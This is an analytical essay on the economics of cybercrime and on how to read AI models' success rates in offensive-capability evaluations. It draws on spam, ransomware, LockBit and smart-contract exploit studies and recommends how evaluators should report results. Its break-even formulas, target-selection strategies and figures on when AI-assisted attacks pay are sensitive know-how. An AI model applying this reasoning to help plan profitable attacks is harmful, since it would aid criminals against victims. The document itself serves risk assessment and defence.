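A higher average also doesn't necessarily mean that a model can solve new tasks. Milletarì and Kundu compared the open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B before and after extra training on office tasks. Its average rose from about 52% to 61%. With five attempts per task, the difference was no longer statistically significant, and with 20 it had almost disappeared. The training seems mainly to have made the model more reliable at tasks it could already solve sometimes. A comparable improvement in attack skills would help an attacker who has one attempt far more than an attacker who has twenty.

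### Failures that repeat

A model that has failed a task once often fails it again. *RetryRoute* (2026), a study of image editing, reports that a retry with the same model succeeded only 17% to 53% as often as a first try. It also proves that differences in difficulty between tasks would alone produce lower success on retries, even if the runs on each task were independent.

Sometimes the model also makes the same mistake each time. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) tested six models on following paths through images, where the answer is a sequence of colours. When two runs both got an image wrong, they gave the same wrong sequence 42% to 74% of the time, which would be rare if the errors were random. *MortarBench* (2026) offers weaker evidence from mortgage questions, each paired with two different sets of documents. When a model got one version wrong, it was 3 to 10.7 times as likely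 to get the other wrong. The study attributes most errors to consistent false beliefs, but differences in difficulty between questions would also produce such ratios.

How often a failure repeats depends on its cause. *CausalDS* (2026) tested agents on data analysis and found that when a data-science error occurred in one run, it occurred in all three 52% of the time, compared with 36% for reasoning errors and 8% for tool or software failures. Retrying is therefore more likely to help after a tool or software failure than after an error in data science or reasoning.

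A token budget that is too small can also make every run fail, as on The Last Ones. Safety filters may have a similar effect, because a filter that blocks a request once will probably block it again. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues counted a refusal as a failure.

An attacker whose model keeps failing may do better to switch models. On the security repair tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 33 tasks that GPT-6 Astra never solved, and GPT-6 Astra solved 17 that Claude Opus 5.5 never solved. The three best agents together solved 226 of the 250 tasks at least once, compared with 198 for the best one alone. Testing a single model can underestimate what a targeted attacker with access to several could do.

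Shared causes affect an attacker who tries many targets once each differently. Suppose all 1,000 targets run the same software, and there is a 10% chance that the attack works on it. The expected number of successes is still 100, because an expected total doesn't depend on independence, but the attacker will get either 1,000 successes or none. The average is a good guide to the actual result only if the attack succeeds or fails on each target for largely separate reasons.

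### When the easy targets run out

A wide-net attacker can ignore uneven difficulty only while there are untried targets. After one attempt on every target, the attacker has to retry those where the first attempt failed. The table shows the expected total number of successes when an attacker works through 1,000 targets in rounds, skipping those already successfully attacked. The average success rate in the first round is 10% in all three cases.

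| Rounds completed | Every target at 10% | 200 targets at 50%, the rest at 0% | 100 targets at 100%, the rest at 0% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 190 | 150 | 100 |
| 5 | 410 | 194 | 100 |
| 10 | 651 | 200 | 100 |

In the middle case, a success takes ten attempts in the first round, 18 in the second and 34 in the third, so the cost per success more than triples even though the model and its price stay the same. Someone who knew only the average success rate from a test would predict the first round correctly but overestimate the success rate in every later round.

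Golden Gate Institute's *The Cybersecurity Equilibrium* quotes an expert panel member describing this happening with ransomware. When a cheap new exploit appears, the gangs all use it at once and scan the internet for vulnerable organisations. Within a couple of weeks they have "used up" the victims, and attacks fall until the next exploit arrives. Because several gangs are attacking the same organisations, each runs out of victims sooner than its own number of attempts would suggest.

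The article also points out that other steps start to limit the attacker. Someone with a cheap way into hundreds of networks still needs skilled people to exploit the access and a way to launder the money. Multiplying a success rate by the number of computers on the internet would therefore greatly overestimate the number of successful crimes.

### What evaluators should publish

Evaluators should publish the number of runs and successes for every task, as well as the average. One run per task isn't enough. In the ten-task example, it would give one success on average for either model, so the result couldn't tell the two apart. With ten runs per task, the all-or-nothing model would score ten out of ten on one task and zero on the rest. The model with equal rates would typically score zero on three or four tasks, one on about four, and two or more on the others, so some tasks it can sometimes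 do would look impossible by chance.

If the full list would be too long, a report can give a shorter summary. *Bank-World* (2026), a test of agents on banking work, reports how many of its 25 tasks a model solved in none, some and all of eight runs. One model solved 19 tasks in some runs, 6 in none and 0 in all eight. Another solved 11 in some runs, 8 in none and 6 in all eight. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), a testing exercise that included cyber tasks, suggests reporting pass@k where one success is enough. But a pass@k score alone also hides which tasks a model solves reliably. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), agents solved 24 tasks at least once over repeated runs, but only 12 of them every time.

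The number of tasks matters as well as the number of runs. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks with 20 runs each, and calculated a standard error of 7.3 percentage points for the average over all tasks of that kind. Treating the 400 runs as 400 separate tasks would have given 2.5 points, which greatly understates the uncertainty. More runs per task give a better estimate for a targeted attacker, whose target may resemble one of those tasks. An estimate for a wide-net attacker needs more tasks, and they have to resemble the targets such an attacker would find, because extra runs can't correct an unrepresentative selection.

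Evaluators can also use per-task counts to make some predictions about what would happen with more attempts than they ran. Schaeffer and colleagues fitted a curve to the spread of success rates across tasks and used it to forecast how quickly success would rise with further attempts. On artificial data with a known answer, their error was about a tenth of the error from the usual method.

For each run, evaluators should record whether it succeeded, what it cost and, if it failed, why. Readers could then tell a software crash, which a retry may fix, from a mistake the model makes every time. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues released the records of all 4,400 runs on their 100 public tasks and kept the other 150 tasks private. Full records of successful attacks could help attackers, so tests of dangerous capabilities may need to withhold more. A list of numbered tasks with their counts, costs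 and broad reasons for failure would reveal very little.

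## The lowest success rate at which an attack pays

A criminal deciding whether to attack needs to know what a success would bring in as well as what it costs. A success on Irregular's cryptography challenge cost about $224, which would be profitable if it brought in $10,000 but not if it brought in $100. The break-even success rate is the rate at which the expected gain from an attempt equals its cost. Below that rate, each further attempt adds to the attacker's expected loss.

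### Cost divided by gain

The usual derivation is by Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, considers a population in which a share d are viable targets, meaning that they yield a gain if attacked. Attacking a viable target earns a net gain G, and attacking anyone else loses C, the cost of an attack. Someone who attacks everyone can therefore expect to earn, per target:

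*d × G − (1 − d) × C*

This is positive only if:

*d > C ÷ (G + C)*

G is the net gain from a success and C is the cost of an attempt, so G + C is the gross gain. The break-even success rate is the cost divided by the gross gain, or C / (G + C). If 1% of targets are viable and an attempt costs $1, a success has to bring in $100 for the attacker to break even, a net gain of 99 times the cost.

In this model, attacks on viable targets always work, so the share of viable targets is also the success rate. An AI model's success rate is the share of targets that have a usable flaw multiplied by the share of those flaws that the AI model can exploit. Most tests measure only the second share, because every task in them has a solution. If one target in a thousand has a usable flaw, an AI model that solves half of its test tasks would succeed in only 0.05% of runs.

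The cost of an attempt may also depend on how many targets there are. Herley, in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, calls an attack scalable if its total cost grows much more slowly than the number of targets. Scam emails and self-spreading malware are scalable because doubling the number of targets adds little to the cost. Attacks that need work on each target, such as an email based on research into the recipient, are non-scalable. By this definition, an attack by an AI agent is non-scalable, because 2,000 runs cost about twice as much as 1,000. It can still pay at a low success rate if each run is cheap enough.

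### Picking targets

An attacker who would lose money by attacking everyone may still profit by choosing targets well. In one of Herley's examples, the net gain is nine times the cost, so the break-even rate is 10%, but only 1% of people are viable targets. The attacker can't tell who is viable, but can score people on visible traits, such as where they live or work. A random viable target scores higher than a random non-viable one 90% of the time.

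The most profitable strategy is then to attack only people with high scores, who make up 34% of the viable targets and 1.3% of everyone else. About 21% of these attacks succeed, twice the break-even rate. The attacker leaves the other two thirds of the viable targets alone because reaching them would mean attacking too many people who yield nothing. If 10% of people were viable, the same attacker would go after 82% of the viable targets. A tenfold fall in the share of people who are viable therefore cuts the number of victims by a factor of about 24.

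Herley uses this to explain the implausible stories in scam emails. Sending the emails costs almost nothing, but corresponding with the people who reply takes a lot of work. A story about a fortune in Nigeria puts off nearly everyone except the most gullible, so the scammer wastes less time on people who would never pay.

Attackers have the most trouble choosing good targets when viable ones are rare. If one person in 10,000 is viable and the attacker needs one success in 20 attacks, the attacker must find a visible feature about 500 times as common among viable targets as among others. Herley points out that learning to recognise such features takes many examples of viable targets, which the attacker doesn't have.

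### Access is not yet money

This kind of attacker gains nothing from a break-in until it produces money. Herley gives the example of stolen bank passwords. Banks can reverse most transfers once they discover a fraud, so thieves recruit "money mules", who receive the stolen money and send it on in a form the bank can't reverse. Each mule is useful only once or twice. A thief with a million passwords and ten mules is limited by the number of mules, so doubling the success rate at stealing passwords would add almost nothing to the thief's income.

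Access on its own can be worth very little. According to Herley, criminals could sell control of infected computers in developed countries for about $100 to $180 per thousand, or 10 to 18 cents each. The break-even calculation must use what the attacker can collect, minus the cost of collecting it, not the victim's bank balance.

Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Breach 100+ Firms for $50 Each, NorForge Reports*, describes a single attacker who spent roughly $5,000 using open-source AI tools to break into more than 100 company websites. The agents took under 23 hours per intrusion on average and installed tools that would let the attacker return, apparently to steal customers' card details later. The $50 per company is the price of access. Whether the campaign made a profit depends on how many cards the attacker could steal and sell before the companies noticed.

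### Twenty-eight sales from 350 million emails

Spam is the classic example of a crime that can be profitable at a tiny success rate, but for years nobody outside the business had measured that rate. Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues measured it in *Spamalytics* (2008) by infiltrating Storm, a botnet (a network of infected computers under criminals' control). Storm's operators passed orders through relay machines to the computers that sent the spam. The researchers ran eight of these relays and changed the links in the emails so that anyone who clicked reached their copy of an online pharmacy instead of the real one. Visitors could fill a shopping basket but got an error message when they tried to check out.

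Over 26 days, the botnet tried to send about 348 million pharmacy emails through these relays. Mail servers accepted roughly a quarter of them. The site received 10,522 visits from what appeared to be real users, and 28 people tried to buy something. Kanich and colleagues count these as sales, though they couldn't check that the buyers would have paid. That is one sale per 12.4 million attempted emails, a success rate of 0.0000081%. The success rate per visit was 0.27%, more than 30,000 times as high.

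The 28 baskets were worth $2,731.88, or about $98 each. Pharmacies of this kind typically paid the spammer 40% to 50% of a sale, so the spammer would have received at most about $49 per sale. Hiring someone to send the emails cost a little under $80 per million at the time, or about $0.00008 per email. Dividing that by $49 gives a break-even rate of about 0.00016%, roughly 20 times the rate the researchers measured. A spammer who paid the market price would have spent over $25,000 to earn less than $1,400.

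The campaign made 28 sales but needed more than 500 to break even. Chance can't explain a gap that large, because with 28 sales, the true average for a campaign of this size could plausibly be from 19 to 40.

Yet Storm kept sending pharmacy spam. Kanich and colleagues suggest that the botnet's operators ran the pharmacy campaign themselves and so didn't pay the market price. Their evidence is that the pharmacy emails went to almost the same mix of email providers as the emails that spread Storm itself, which only the operators would have sent. The operators' main cost would have been the work of perhaps two or three good programmers. The researchers' relays handled only about 1.5% of the botnet. Scaling up gives sales of around $3.5 million a year, of which the operators might have kept half, though the researchers caution that this is an extrapolation from one campaign. If they are right,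 Storm's operators could profit from a success rate at which a spammer who hired a botnet would have lost heavily.

At the success rates in the Storm figures, even eight thousandths of a cent per email was far too much for spam to be profitable. Herley treats spam as costing approximately nothing, which would make any success rate above zero profitable, but that approximation fails when success rates are low enough.

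The researchers also measured infections in a separate campaign, in which Storm sent about 84 million fake postcard notices that tried to get people to install its software. The researchers replaced that software with a harmless program, which ran on 316 computers. An email in this campaign was therefore 47 times as likely to produce an infection as a pharmacy email was to produce a sale. However, at the prices Herley reports from a few years later, 316 infected computers would have sold for at most $57, while hiring someone to send the emails would have cost about $6,700.

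### Two flaws in 2,849 contracts

Smart contracts are programs on a blockchain that hold and transfer digital assets automatically. Their code is often public, and a flaw may let an outsider withdraw the assets directly. Attackers therefore avoid much of the usual difficulty of turning access into money, and researchers can calculate what an attack would earn by running it on a simulated copy of the blockchain.

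In a study that Anthropic published in December 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues gave AI agents 2,849 recently created contracts with no known flaws. GPT-5 examined each contract once, at an average cost of $1.22 and a total of $3,476. It found two exploitable flaws, and exploiting them earned $3,694 in simulation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found the same two flaws.

GPT-5 succeeded in 2 of 2,849 attempts, or 0.070%. At a cost of $1.22 per attempt and an average gain of $1,847 per exploit, the break-even rate is $1.22 ÷ $1,847, or 0.066%. GPT-5's success rate was just above this, which left a profit of $218. Xiao and colleagues conclude that profitable autonomous exploitation is technically feasible.

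The $218 profit is too small to show that such scanning would usually pay. One flaw yielded about $2,500 and the other about $1,200, so finding either one alone would have meant a loss. With just two successes, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.009% to 0.25%, or from one eighth of the break-even rate to nearly four times it. The $3,476 cost also covers only the use of the model. At $30 an hour, the profit would pay for about seven hours of work, which is not enough to build and run the system.

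The timing of the study's scan also made the profit look smaller than it might have been. The contract with the larger flaw held much more in June, when the same exploit could have earned nearly $19,000. With those earnings, the average gain would have been about $10,000 and the break-even rate about 0.012%. An attacker who scans new contracts continuously would be more likely to find a contract when it holds that much than one who scans once in October.

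Xiao and colleagues also selected the 2,849 contracts from a larger set, the 9.4 million created on one blockchain over six months. They kept contracts that implemented a standard type of token, had traded in September, had published code and had at least $1,000 available for trading. Running GPT-5 on all 9.4 million would have cost about $11.5 million. The filters needed no AI, and the requirement for a standard token alone removed more than 99% of the contracts. Xiao and colleagues expect that attackers could do better by also using a contract's history and patterns in its code.

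The study's main benchmark, SCONE-bench, gives much higher rates. It contains 405 contracts that real attackers exploited between 2020 and 2025, and ten models together exploited 51% of them. As Xiao and colleagues acknowledge, these results can't show that attacks would be profitable, because the researchers already knew that every contract had a flaw. Two flaws also accounted for 92% of the models' gains from contracts that attackers exploited after the models' training data ended.

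Success rates also don't measure how much the attacker takes. On one contract, GPT-5 took $1.12 million and Claude Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million, because Opus also attacked other places affected by the same flaw. Each run counts as one success, but if the runs had cost the same, Opus could have broken even at about a third of the success rate GPT-5 needed.

The best-known follow-up, *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), tested newer Anthropic models on 12 contracts that real attackers had exploited since January 2026. With up to eight tries at each, Claude Mythos Preview exploited all 12 and took $35 million in simulation, $15 million more than the next-best model. The study shows that models now exploit more flaws and take more money from each. However, it didn't repeat the scan of contracts with no known flaws, so it doesn't show how often a search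 through new contracts would pay.

### Other estimates of profit

Gervais and Zhou (2025), in *AI Agent Smart Contract Exploit Generation*, build the missing step into a formula. Their expected profit from examining one contract is:

*share of contracts with a flaw × chance of finishing in time × chance of producing an exploit × gain − cost*

Gervais and Zhou tested an agent called A1 on 36 smart contracts that attackers had exploited, using six models. The strongest, OpenAI's o3-pro, succeeded in 54% of runs at an average cost of $3.59. They calculate that if one contract in a thousand has an exploitable flaw, an attacker breaks even when an exploit is worth $6,000 and a defender when it is worth $60,000. A tenfold gap would arise if, for example, attackers took all the money at risk and defenders earned a tenth of it as a reward.

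The $6,000 is about right for o3-pro if the model is the only expense, since $3.59 ÷ (0.1% × 54%) is about $6,600. Elsewhere the study adds $3 per contract for computing infrastructure, which would make it about $12,200. Gervais and Zhou estimate that o3-pro had a 46.5% chance of producing an exploit before the historical attack if it started as soon as the flaw appeared, and 21% if it started a week later, so a week's delay more than doubles the gain needed to break even. These estimates are rough, and the study gives both 0.1% and 0.6% as the share of flawed contracts at which o3-pro can still make a profit after a 30-day delay.

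Even a working exploit may earn nothing. A1 exploited 26 of the 36 contracts, but five of those exploits brought in almost no money, and one accounted for $8.59 million of the $9.33 million total.

For ordinary software, *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) used bug bounties, the rewards organisations pay people who report flaws, to put a dollar value on successful attempts. It collected 40 flaws in 25 real systems, with bounties from $10 to $30,485, and gave agents up to three attempts to find each flaw without telling them what it was. The best agent, OpenAI's Codex with the o3 model, succeeded on 12.5% of these tasks and would have earned $3,720 for $123 of computing.

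Agents with the same success rate earned very different amounts. Two agents each found one flaw, a success rate of 2.5%. One spent $66 and found a flaw worth $1,080, for a profit of $1,014, while the other spent $115 and found a flaw worth $125, for a profit of $10.

| Case | Cost per target | Average gain | Break-even rate | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacy spam at market prices (Kanich and colleagues) | $0.00008 | $49 | 0.00016% | 0.0000081% |
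| GPT-5 on new contracts (Xiao and colleagues) | $1.22 | $1,847 | 0.066% | 0.070% |
| Codex with o3 on bounty tasks (Zhang and colleagues) | $3.08 | $744 | 0.41% | 12.5% |

The last row looks far more profitable than the others because every system in that test had a known flaw for which someone had paid a bounty. The bounties would still have covered Codex's computing costs if only one system in 30 had had such a flaw. Bounties are also a poor guide to criminal income, because a criminal might earn much more than the bounty from a flaw or find no way to profit from it.

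### Why most possible attacks don't happen

Most internet users take few precautions, and most come to no harm in a given year. In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, Florêncio and Herley (2011) point out that this is puzzling if attackers exploit whatever weakness they can find. They argue that it happens because an attack on a large population has to be profitable on average. Knowing the name of someone's dog may occasionally get an attacker into their bank account, but finding the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the information is worth. If each name took $2 of work to find and one in 10,000 gave access to an account, the attacker would spend $20,000 per account.

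On this view, many technically possible attacks are harmless in practice, even though profitable victims exist, because the attacker can't reach those victims without also paying for the attacks that fail. Herley extends the argument to a case in which everyone is vulnerable, but each of 10,000 different attacks works on only one person in 10,000. A profit-seeking attacker would still reach fewer than 1% of the population, because it is so hard to tell which attack would work on whom.

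A low success rate is not always a danger, because an attack may cost more than it brings in. Profit-seeking criminals pose little threat with a model that succeeds in 1% of runs if each run costs $40 and a success brings in $500, since they would spend an average of $4,000 per success. But this conclusion can change as costs and gains change, and it doesn't apply to attackers who don't need to make a profit.

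### How AI could change the calculation

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, argue that language models will make many of these unprofitable attacks pay. They use a toy model in which the value of an attack is the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding a flaw and developing a way to exploit it. Combining this with Herley's model gives a more general break-even rate:

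*(cost per attempt + development cost ÷ number of targets) ÷ gain per success*

Criminals have mostly ignored software with few users because of development costs. Suppose a success brings in $100 and attempts cost almost nothing. If an attack on a program with ten million users costs $100,000 to develop, that is one cent per user, and the break-even rate is 0.01%. An attack on an obscure program with 10,000 users might cost only $20,000 to develop, but that is $2 per user, and the break-even rate is 2%. If AI reduced the $20,000 to $1,000, the break-even rate would fall to 0.1%. Carlini and colleagues expect AI to be most useful against such software because its flaws are easier to find.

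They also expect AI to increase the gain per success. Ransomware attacks are the same for every victim, although many victims have backups or would pay more to protect something else. A language model could read each victim's files and look for whatever is most valuable in each case. Tailoring attacks to individuals would also weaken Herley's example of the 10,000 attacks, because an attacker who could cheaply work out what each person is vulnerable to would no longer face 10,000 tiny groups of victims.

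To test part of this, Carlini and colleagues had language models search half a million emails from Enron, a failed energy company. A conventional tool found slightly more than 300 passwords, and just under 70% of its results were correct. A language model found over 600, with more than 95% correct, but processing the emails cost $60 to $100, compared with $1.50 for the conventional tool. The researchers calculate that the model would be the better choice if a password were worth more than 40 cents. They accept that some of their attacks were still too expensive to use widely, and expect falling prices to change this.

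Carlini and colleagues also say that unreliable models are much less of a problem for criminals than for most businesses, since an attack that fails 1% or 10% of the time loses only that share of its value. This argument holds for the success rates it concerns, which are 90% or more. At a success rate of 1%, the attacker loses 99% of the value and still pays for every attempt, so whether the attack is worthwhile depends on how much the failures cost.

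### Which terms have moved

The evidence is strongest for the cost per attempt. An agent can now examine a contract for $1.22, and one person broke into more than 100 companies for about $5,000. *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (Forlini, 2026) describes hackers as turning into "AI agent babysitters", which suggests that each attempt also takes less human work. Xiao and colleagues found that the number of tokens Claude models needed for a successful exploit fell by about 70% over four generations. That figure excludes failed runs, which made up nearly all of the cost of a search, so it doesn't show that the cost of a search fell by the same amount.

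AI has also made it cheaper to identify viable targets, at least where the attacker can test an exploit in private. Herley assumes that attackers learn whether a target is viable only by attacking it. With smart contracts, the agent first tests its exploit on a simulated copy. GPT-5's 0.070% is the success rate for these simulated runs. An attacker would have needed to make only two real attempts, both likely to succeed, and could have left the other 2,847 contracts alone. The failed runs would have cost only the money spent on computing. Attackers could do something similar with any software they can install on their own machines, but not with a company network they can examine only from outside or a person they hope to deceive.

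Gains per success have risen in simulation, and Cheng and colleagues attribute part of the increase in revenue to newer models taking more money from each flaw. Real gains would be smaller whenever someone else got to the flaw first. In the study by Xiao and colleagues, a real attacker independently found the smaller flaw and took about $1,000 four days after the agent discovered it. An anonymous volunteer rescued the money exposed by the larger flaw. Defenders can also run the same agents before releasing a contract, which would leave fewer viable targets and reduce the attacker's success rate.

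Outside cryptocurrency, there is much less evidence that AI has made it easier to turn access into money. The Enron experiment shows that a model can find material a criminal might use, but not that victims would pay. Cheaper break-ins may therefore help an attacker less than the fall in price suggests. If recruiting mules, laundering and fees use up 90% of what a criminal steals, the break-even success rate is ten times what it would be if the criminal kept everything.

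## Rare large payoffs and limited budgets

Suppose a criminal can choose between two attacks that each cost $50 per attempt. The small-prize attack succeeds 10% of the time and brings in $1,000. The jackpot attack succeeds 0.01% of the time and brings in $1 million. Both bring in an average of $100 per attempt, so both success rates are above the break-even rate and the average profit is $50.

With $5,000, the criminal can make 100 attempts. The small-prize attack will almost certainly succeed at least once, and will succeed ten times on average. The jackpot attack has a 1% chance of succeeding at all, and if it never does, the criminal loses the whole $5,000. Someone with $5 million can make 100,000 attempts and will almost certainly win at least one jackpot.

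### Running out of money before the first success

An attacker runs out of money before the first success if every affordable attempt fails. With a success rate of p, the formula for repeated attempts puts the chance of this at:

*(1 − p)^(budget ÷ cost per attempt)*

When p is small, this is close to e^(−budget ÷ expected cost per success), where e is about 2.718. The chance therefore depends on the ratio of the budget to the expected cost per success, which is $500 for the small-prize attack and $500,000 for the jackpot attack.

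| Budget | Attempts | Chance of running out, small-prize attack | Chance of running out, jackpot attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | 10 | 35% | 99.9% |
| $5,000 | 100 | 0.003% | 99% |
| $50,000 | 1,000 | Practically zero | 90% |
| $500,000 | 10,000 | Practically zero | 37% |
| $5 million | 100,000 | Practically zero | 0.005% |

The size of the prize doesn't affect the chance of success. If the jackpot rose to $100 million, the criminal with $5,000 would still have a 99% chance of losing everything. But if the cost per attempt fell to 50 cents, $5,000 would pay for 10,000 attempts and give a 63% chance of at least one success. Cheaper AI models could therefore bring some jackpot attacks within reach of people who can't afford them today.

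An attacker can still go broke after a first success. Someone who starts the small-prize attack with $500 and spends all the winnings on further attempts has about a 43% chance of eventually losing everything, even though the attack is profitable on average.

It makes little difference to victims whether the money belongs to one attacker or many. A thousand criminals with $5,000 each can make the same 100,000 attempts as one criminal with $5 million, and will get the same ten large payoffs on average, though about 990 of them will lose all their money. Small budgets protect victims only if most people with small budgets choose not to try.

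### Why a few successes give a misleading average

In a heavy-tailed payoff distribution, the largest gains are rare but make up much of the total. A common model is the power law, in which the share of payoffs above a given size x is proportional to x^(−a). If a is 1, payoffs above $10 million are a tenth as common as payoffs above $1 million. The distribution then has no finite average, so sample averages tend to keep growing with more data. If a is between 1 and 2, the average is finite, but sample averages approach it very slowly. Real payoffs have an upper limit because victims have limited money, but that limit may be far above any payoff in a small sample.

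As a simpler example, suppose 99% of successful attacks bring in $10,000 and 1% bring in $10 million. The true average is $109,900, but no sample of ten successes can give an average close to that. There is a 90% chance that the sample includes no large payoff, which makes its average $10,000, eleven times too low. With one large payoff, the average is about $1 million, nine times too high.

Underestimating the average gain also makes the break-even rate look too high. At $50 per attempt, the break-even rate is 0.5% if the average gain is $10,000, but only 0.045% with the true average. An evaluator who had seen only small payoffs would dismiss a success rate of 0.1% as unprofitable, even though the attempts would bring in more than twice what they cost. The smart-contract scan produced only two successes, so it provides little evidence about the largest payoffs.

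### When it pays to work on one target

*The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (Herley, 2010) examines when an attacker should put effort into individual targets. Because scalable attacks reach far more people, the targeted attacker has to earn more from each target.

Suppose two attackers have $5,000 each. One sends a mass attack to a million people, at half a cent each. The other spends $50 on each of 100 people. To earn as much as the mass attacker, the targeted attacker needs 10,000 times the expected gain per person. If the extra work raises the success rate from 0.1% to 10%, a factor of 100, each success must still be worth 100 times as much as one in the mass attack.

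Herley concludes that targeted attacks need value to be highly concentrated in a few people, and visible so that the attacker can find them. Wealth is concentrated in this way, with fewer than 2% of people in the US having above-average wealth, according to Herley. A targeted attacker should ignore nearly everyone else, because attacking them lowers the average gain.

Knowing which targets are rich matters most to attackers with little money. Suppose that one person in a group of 1,000 has $1 million to steal and the others have $100 each. An attempt costs $50 and succeeds 10% of the time. An attacker with $5,000 who can't tell them apart can try 100 people at random. This attacker has only a 1% chance of getting the million, and the other successes will bring in about $1,000. An attacker who knows who the rich person is has a 10% chance of getting the million with a single $50 attempt.

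Ransomware gangs use both approaches. *Insider Threats Loom while Ransom Payment Rates Plummet* (2025), by Coveware, a company that helps victims respond to extortion, describes a split between cheap, high-volume campaigns against medium-sized companies and expensive intrusions at large ones. The Akira gang used a single vulnerability to attack a record number of victims in July and August 2025. Its demands were generally low, but an above-average share of its victims paid.

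Silent Ransom, by contrast, picked prominent law firms, whose confidential files are obviously valuable. Its members phoned employees while posing as IT support, and sometimes walked into offices and persuaded staff to give them access to computers. Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) reports that the gang obtained payments large enough to raise the quarter's average. Herley's argument implies that if AI agents take over some of the work on each target, less valuable victims will become worth individual attention.

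### What the LockBit records contain

The administrator of the ransomware gang LockBit supplies software to partners called affiliates. They carry out the attacks and give the administrator 20% of each ransom. In May 2025, someone broke into the affiliates' control panel and published its database, which covers 18 December 2024 to 29 April 2025. *From Lamborghinis to Ladas*, by Gray, Manatova and colleagues, checked the database against Bitcoin transactions and found 18 ransom payments.

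The share of attacks that led to payment depends heavily on what counts as an attack:

| Starting point | Number | Share leading to payment |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of the ransomware that affiliates prepared | 1,183 | 1.5% |
| Copies that reached a victim's system | 156 | 11.5% |
| Confirmed victims | 118 | 15.3% |
| Victims who negotiated | 81 | 22.2% |

Affiliates typically prepare several copies for one victim, so the 1.5% understates the success rate per target. It also overstates the success rate per attempted break-in, because an affiliate who fails to enter a network may never prepare a copy for it. Compass Security (2025) counted chats in the same leak and found 16 payments in 208 chats, or 8%. The share was 17% among the 97 chats in which the victim contacted the attackers.

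Gray and colleagues compare their 11.5% with a rate of 54% for LockBit's peak years, 2022 to 2024, and attribute the fall to police action against the gang. But the 54% is based on the assumption that each attack came from a different affiliate, and the calculation includes only 148 attacks, while LockBit's website listed 1,876 victims in that period. The 54% looks more like the share of active affiliates who ever received a ransom. The equivalent share in the leaked database is 10 of 54, or 19%, which is still much lower.

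The 18 ransoms came to $2.46 million, an average of about $136,000. One ransom of $2.1 million made up 86% of the total, and the other 17 averaged roughly $20,000. The leaked chat broke off before the largest payment, and the researchers found it only by tracing the commission that the affiliate paid to the administrator. If the database had ended slightly earlier, LockBit would have appeared to earn about a seventh as much.

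Only 10 of the 75 registered affiliate accounts received a ransom, so the average of nearly $33,000 per account before commission would have been a very poor forecast for someone deciding whether to join. The administrator collected about $466,000 in commissions, while the affiliates bore the cost of failed break-ins. Taking commissions from many affiliates did little to steady the administrator's income, since about nine tenths of it came from a single $2.1 million ransom.

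### Recent ransom payments

Coveware's quarterly figures show that the average ransom payment can differ greatly from the typical one. According to SecurityWeek's *Ransomware Payments Dropped in Q3 2025*, 23% of victims paid in the third quarter of 2025. Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* reports that the share fell to about 20% in the next quarter. It fell to a new low in the second quarter of 2026.

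| Quarter | Average payment | Median payment | Average ÷ median |
|---|---|---|---|
| July to September 2025 | About $377,000 | $140,000 | 2.7 |
| October to December 2025 | $591,988 | $325,000 | 1.8 |
| April to June 2026 | $1,880,612 | $150,000 | 12.5 |

Between the last two rows, the average payment more than tripled while the median fell by more than half. Coveware attributes the high average to a handful of unusually large payments. A gang that planned around the average would have expected much larger payments, although the typical paying victim paid much less than before.

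These figures cover only the cases that Coveware handled, and other sources differ widely. The blockchain analysis company Chainalysis, cited in Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low*, put the 2025 payment rate at 28.8% and the median payment at nearly $60,000. Sophos (2026) found that 48% of victims paid when attackers had encrypted their data, and that the median payment was $769,000. Only 56% of the attacks in the Sophos data reached encryption, so about 27% of all the attacks involved both encryption and a payment. That share is close to Chainalysis's payment rate, but the Sophos median is still nearly 13 times as high. Estimates of a gang's likely income therefore depend on which victims each source covers.

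The CL0P gang probably received more payments from a 2023 campaign than from one in 2021, even though a much smaller share of victims paid. The gang buys a zero-day exploit, a way to use a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about, and steals data from as many of the software's users as possible. Coveware estimates that about 25% of victims paid in the 2021 campaign, which targeted more than 100 organisations. In the 2023 campaign, which exploited the file-transfer program MOVEit, only about 2.5% paid, but there were 2,000 to 3,000 victims, which implies 50 to 75 payments.

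But CL0P has to pay for an exploit before it knows whether any victim will pay, and the one from 2021 reportedly sold for a few hundred thousand dollars. Coveware recorded no payments in the 2024 campaign, which affected several hundred organisations, though some victims outside its cases may have paid. A gang needs savings to survive a campaign like that and buy the next exploit.

### Thefts attributed to North Korea

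In February 2025, hackers stole about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, and the FBI blamed North Korea. The *DPRK Crypto Threats Report* lists 656 cryptocurrency security incidents that year, with losses of $3.4 billion. It attributes 79 of them to North Korea, with losses of $2.06 billion. The average loss across those 79 incidents is about $26 million, or about $7 million without Bybit.

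Thefts by other criminals also varied greatly in size. Fortune (2025) reports Chainalysis's finding that three thefts accounted for more than two thirds of the money stolen in 2025. There were also 158,000 thefts from personal wallets. DL News reports that the largest theft was 1,000 times the size of a typical one.

Then in October 2026, hackers took $6.36 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI attributes both this theft and the one from Bybit to a North Korean group called TraderTraitor. TRM Labs' *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto*, published the day after the Binance theft, counts 100 North Korean thefts since 2017, totaling $12.8 billion. Five of them account for $9.1 billion. The average theft is $128 million, nearly twice the average of about $65 million without Binance.

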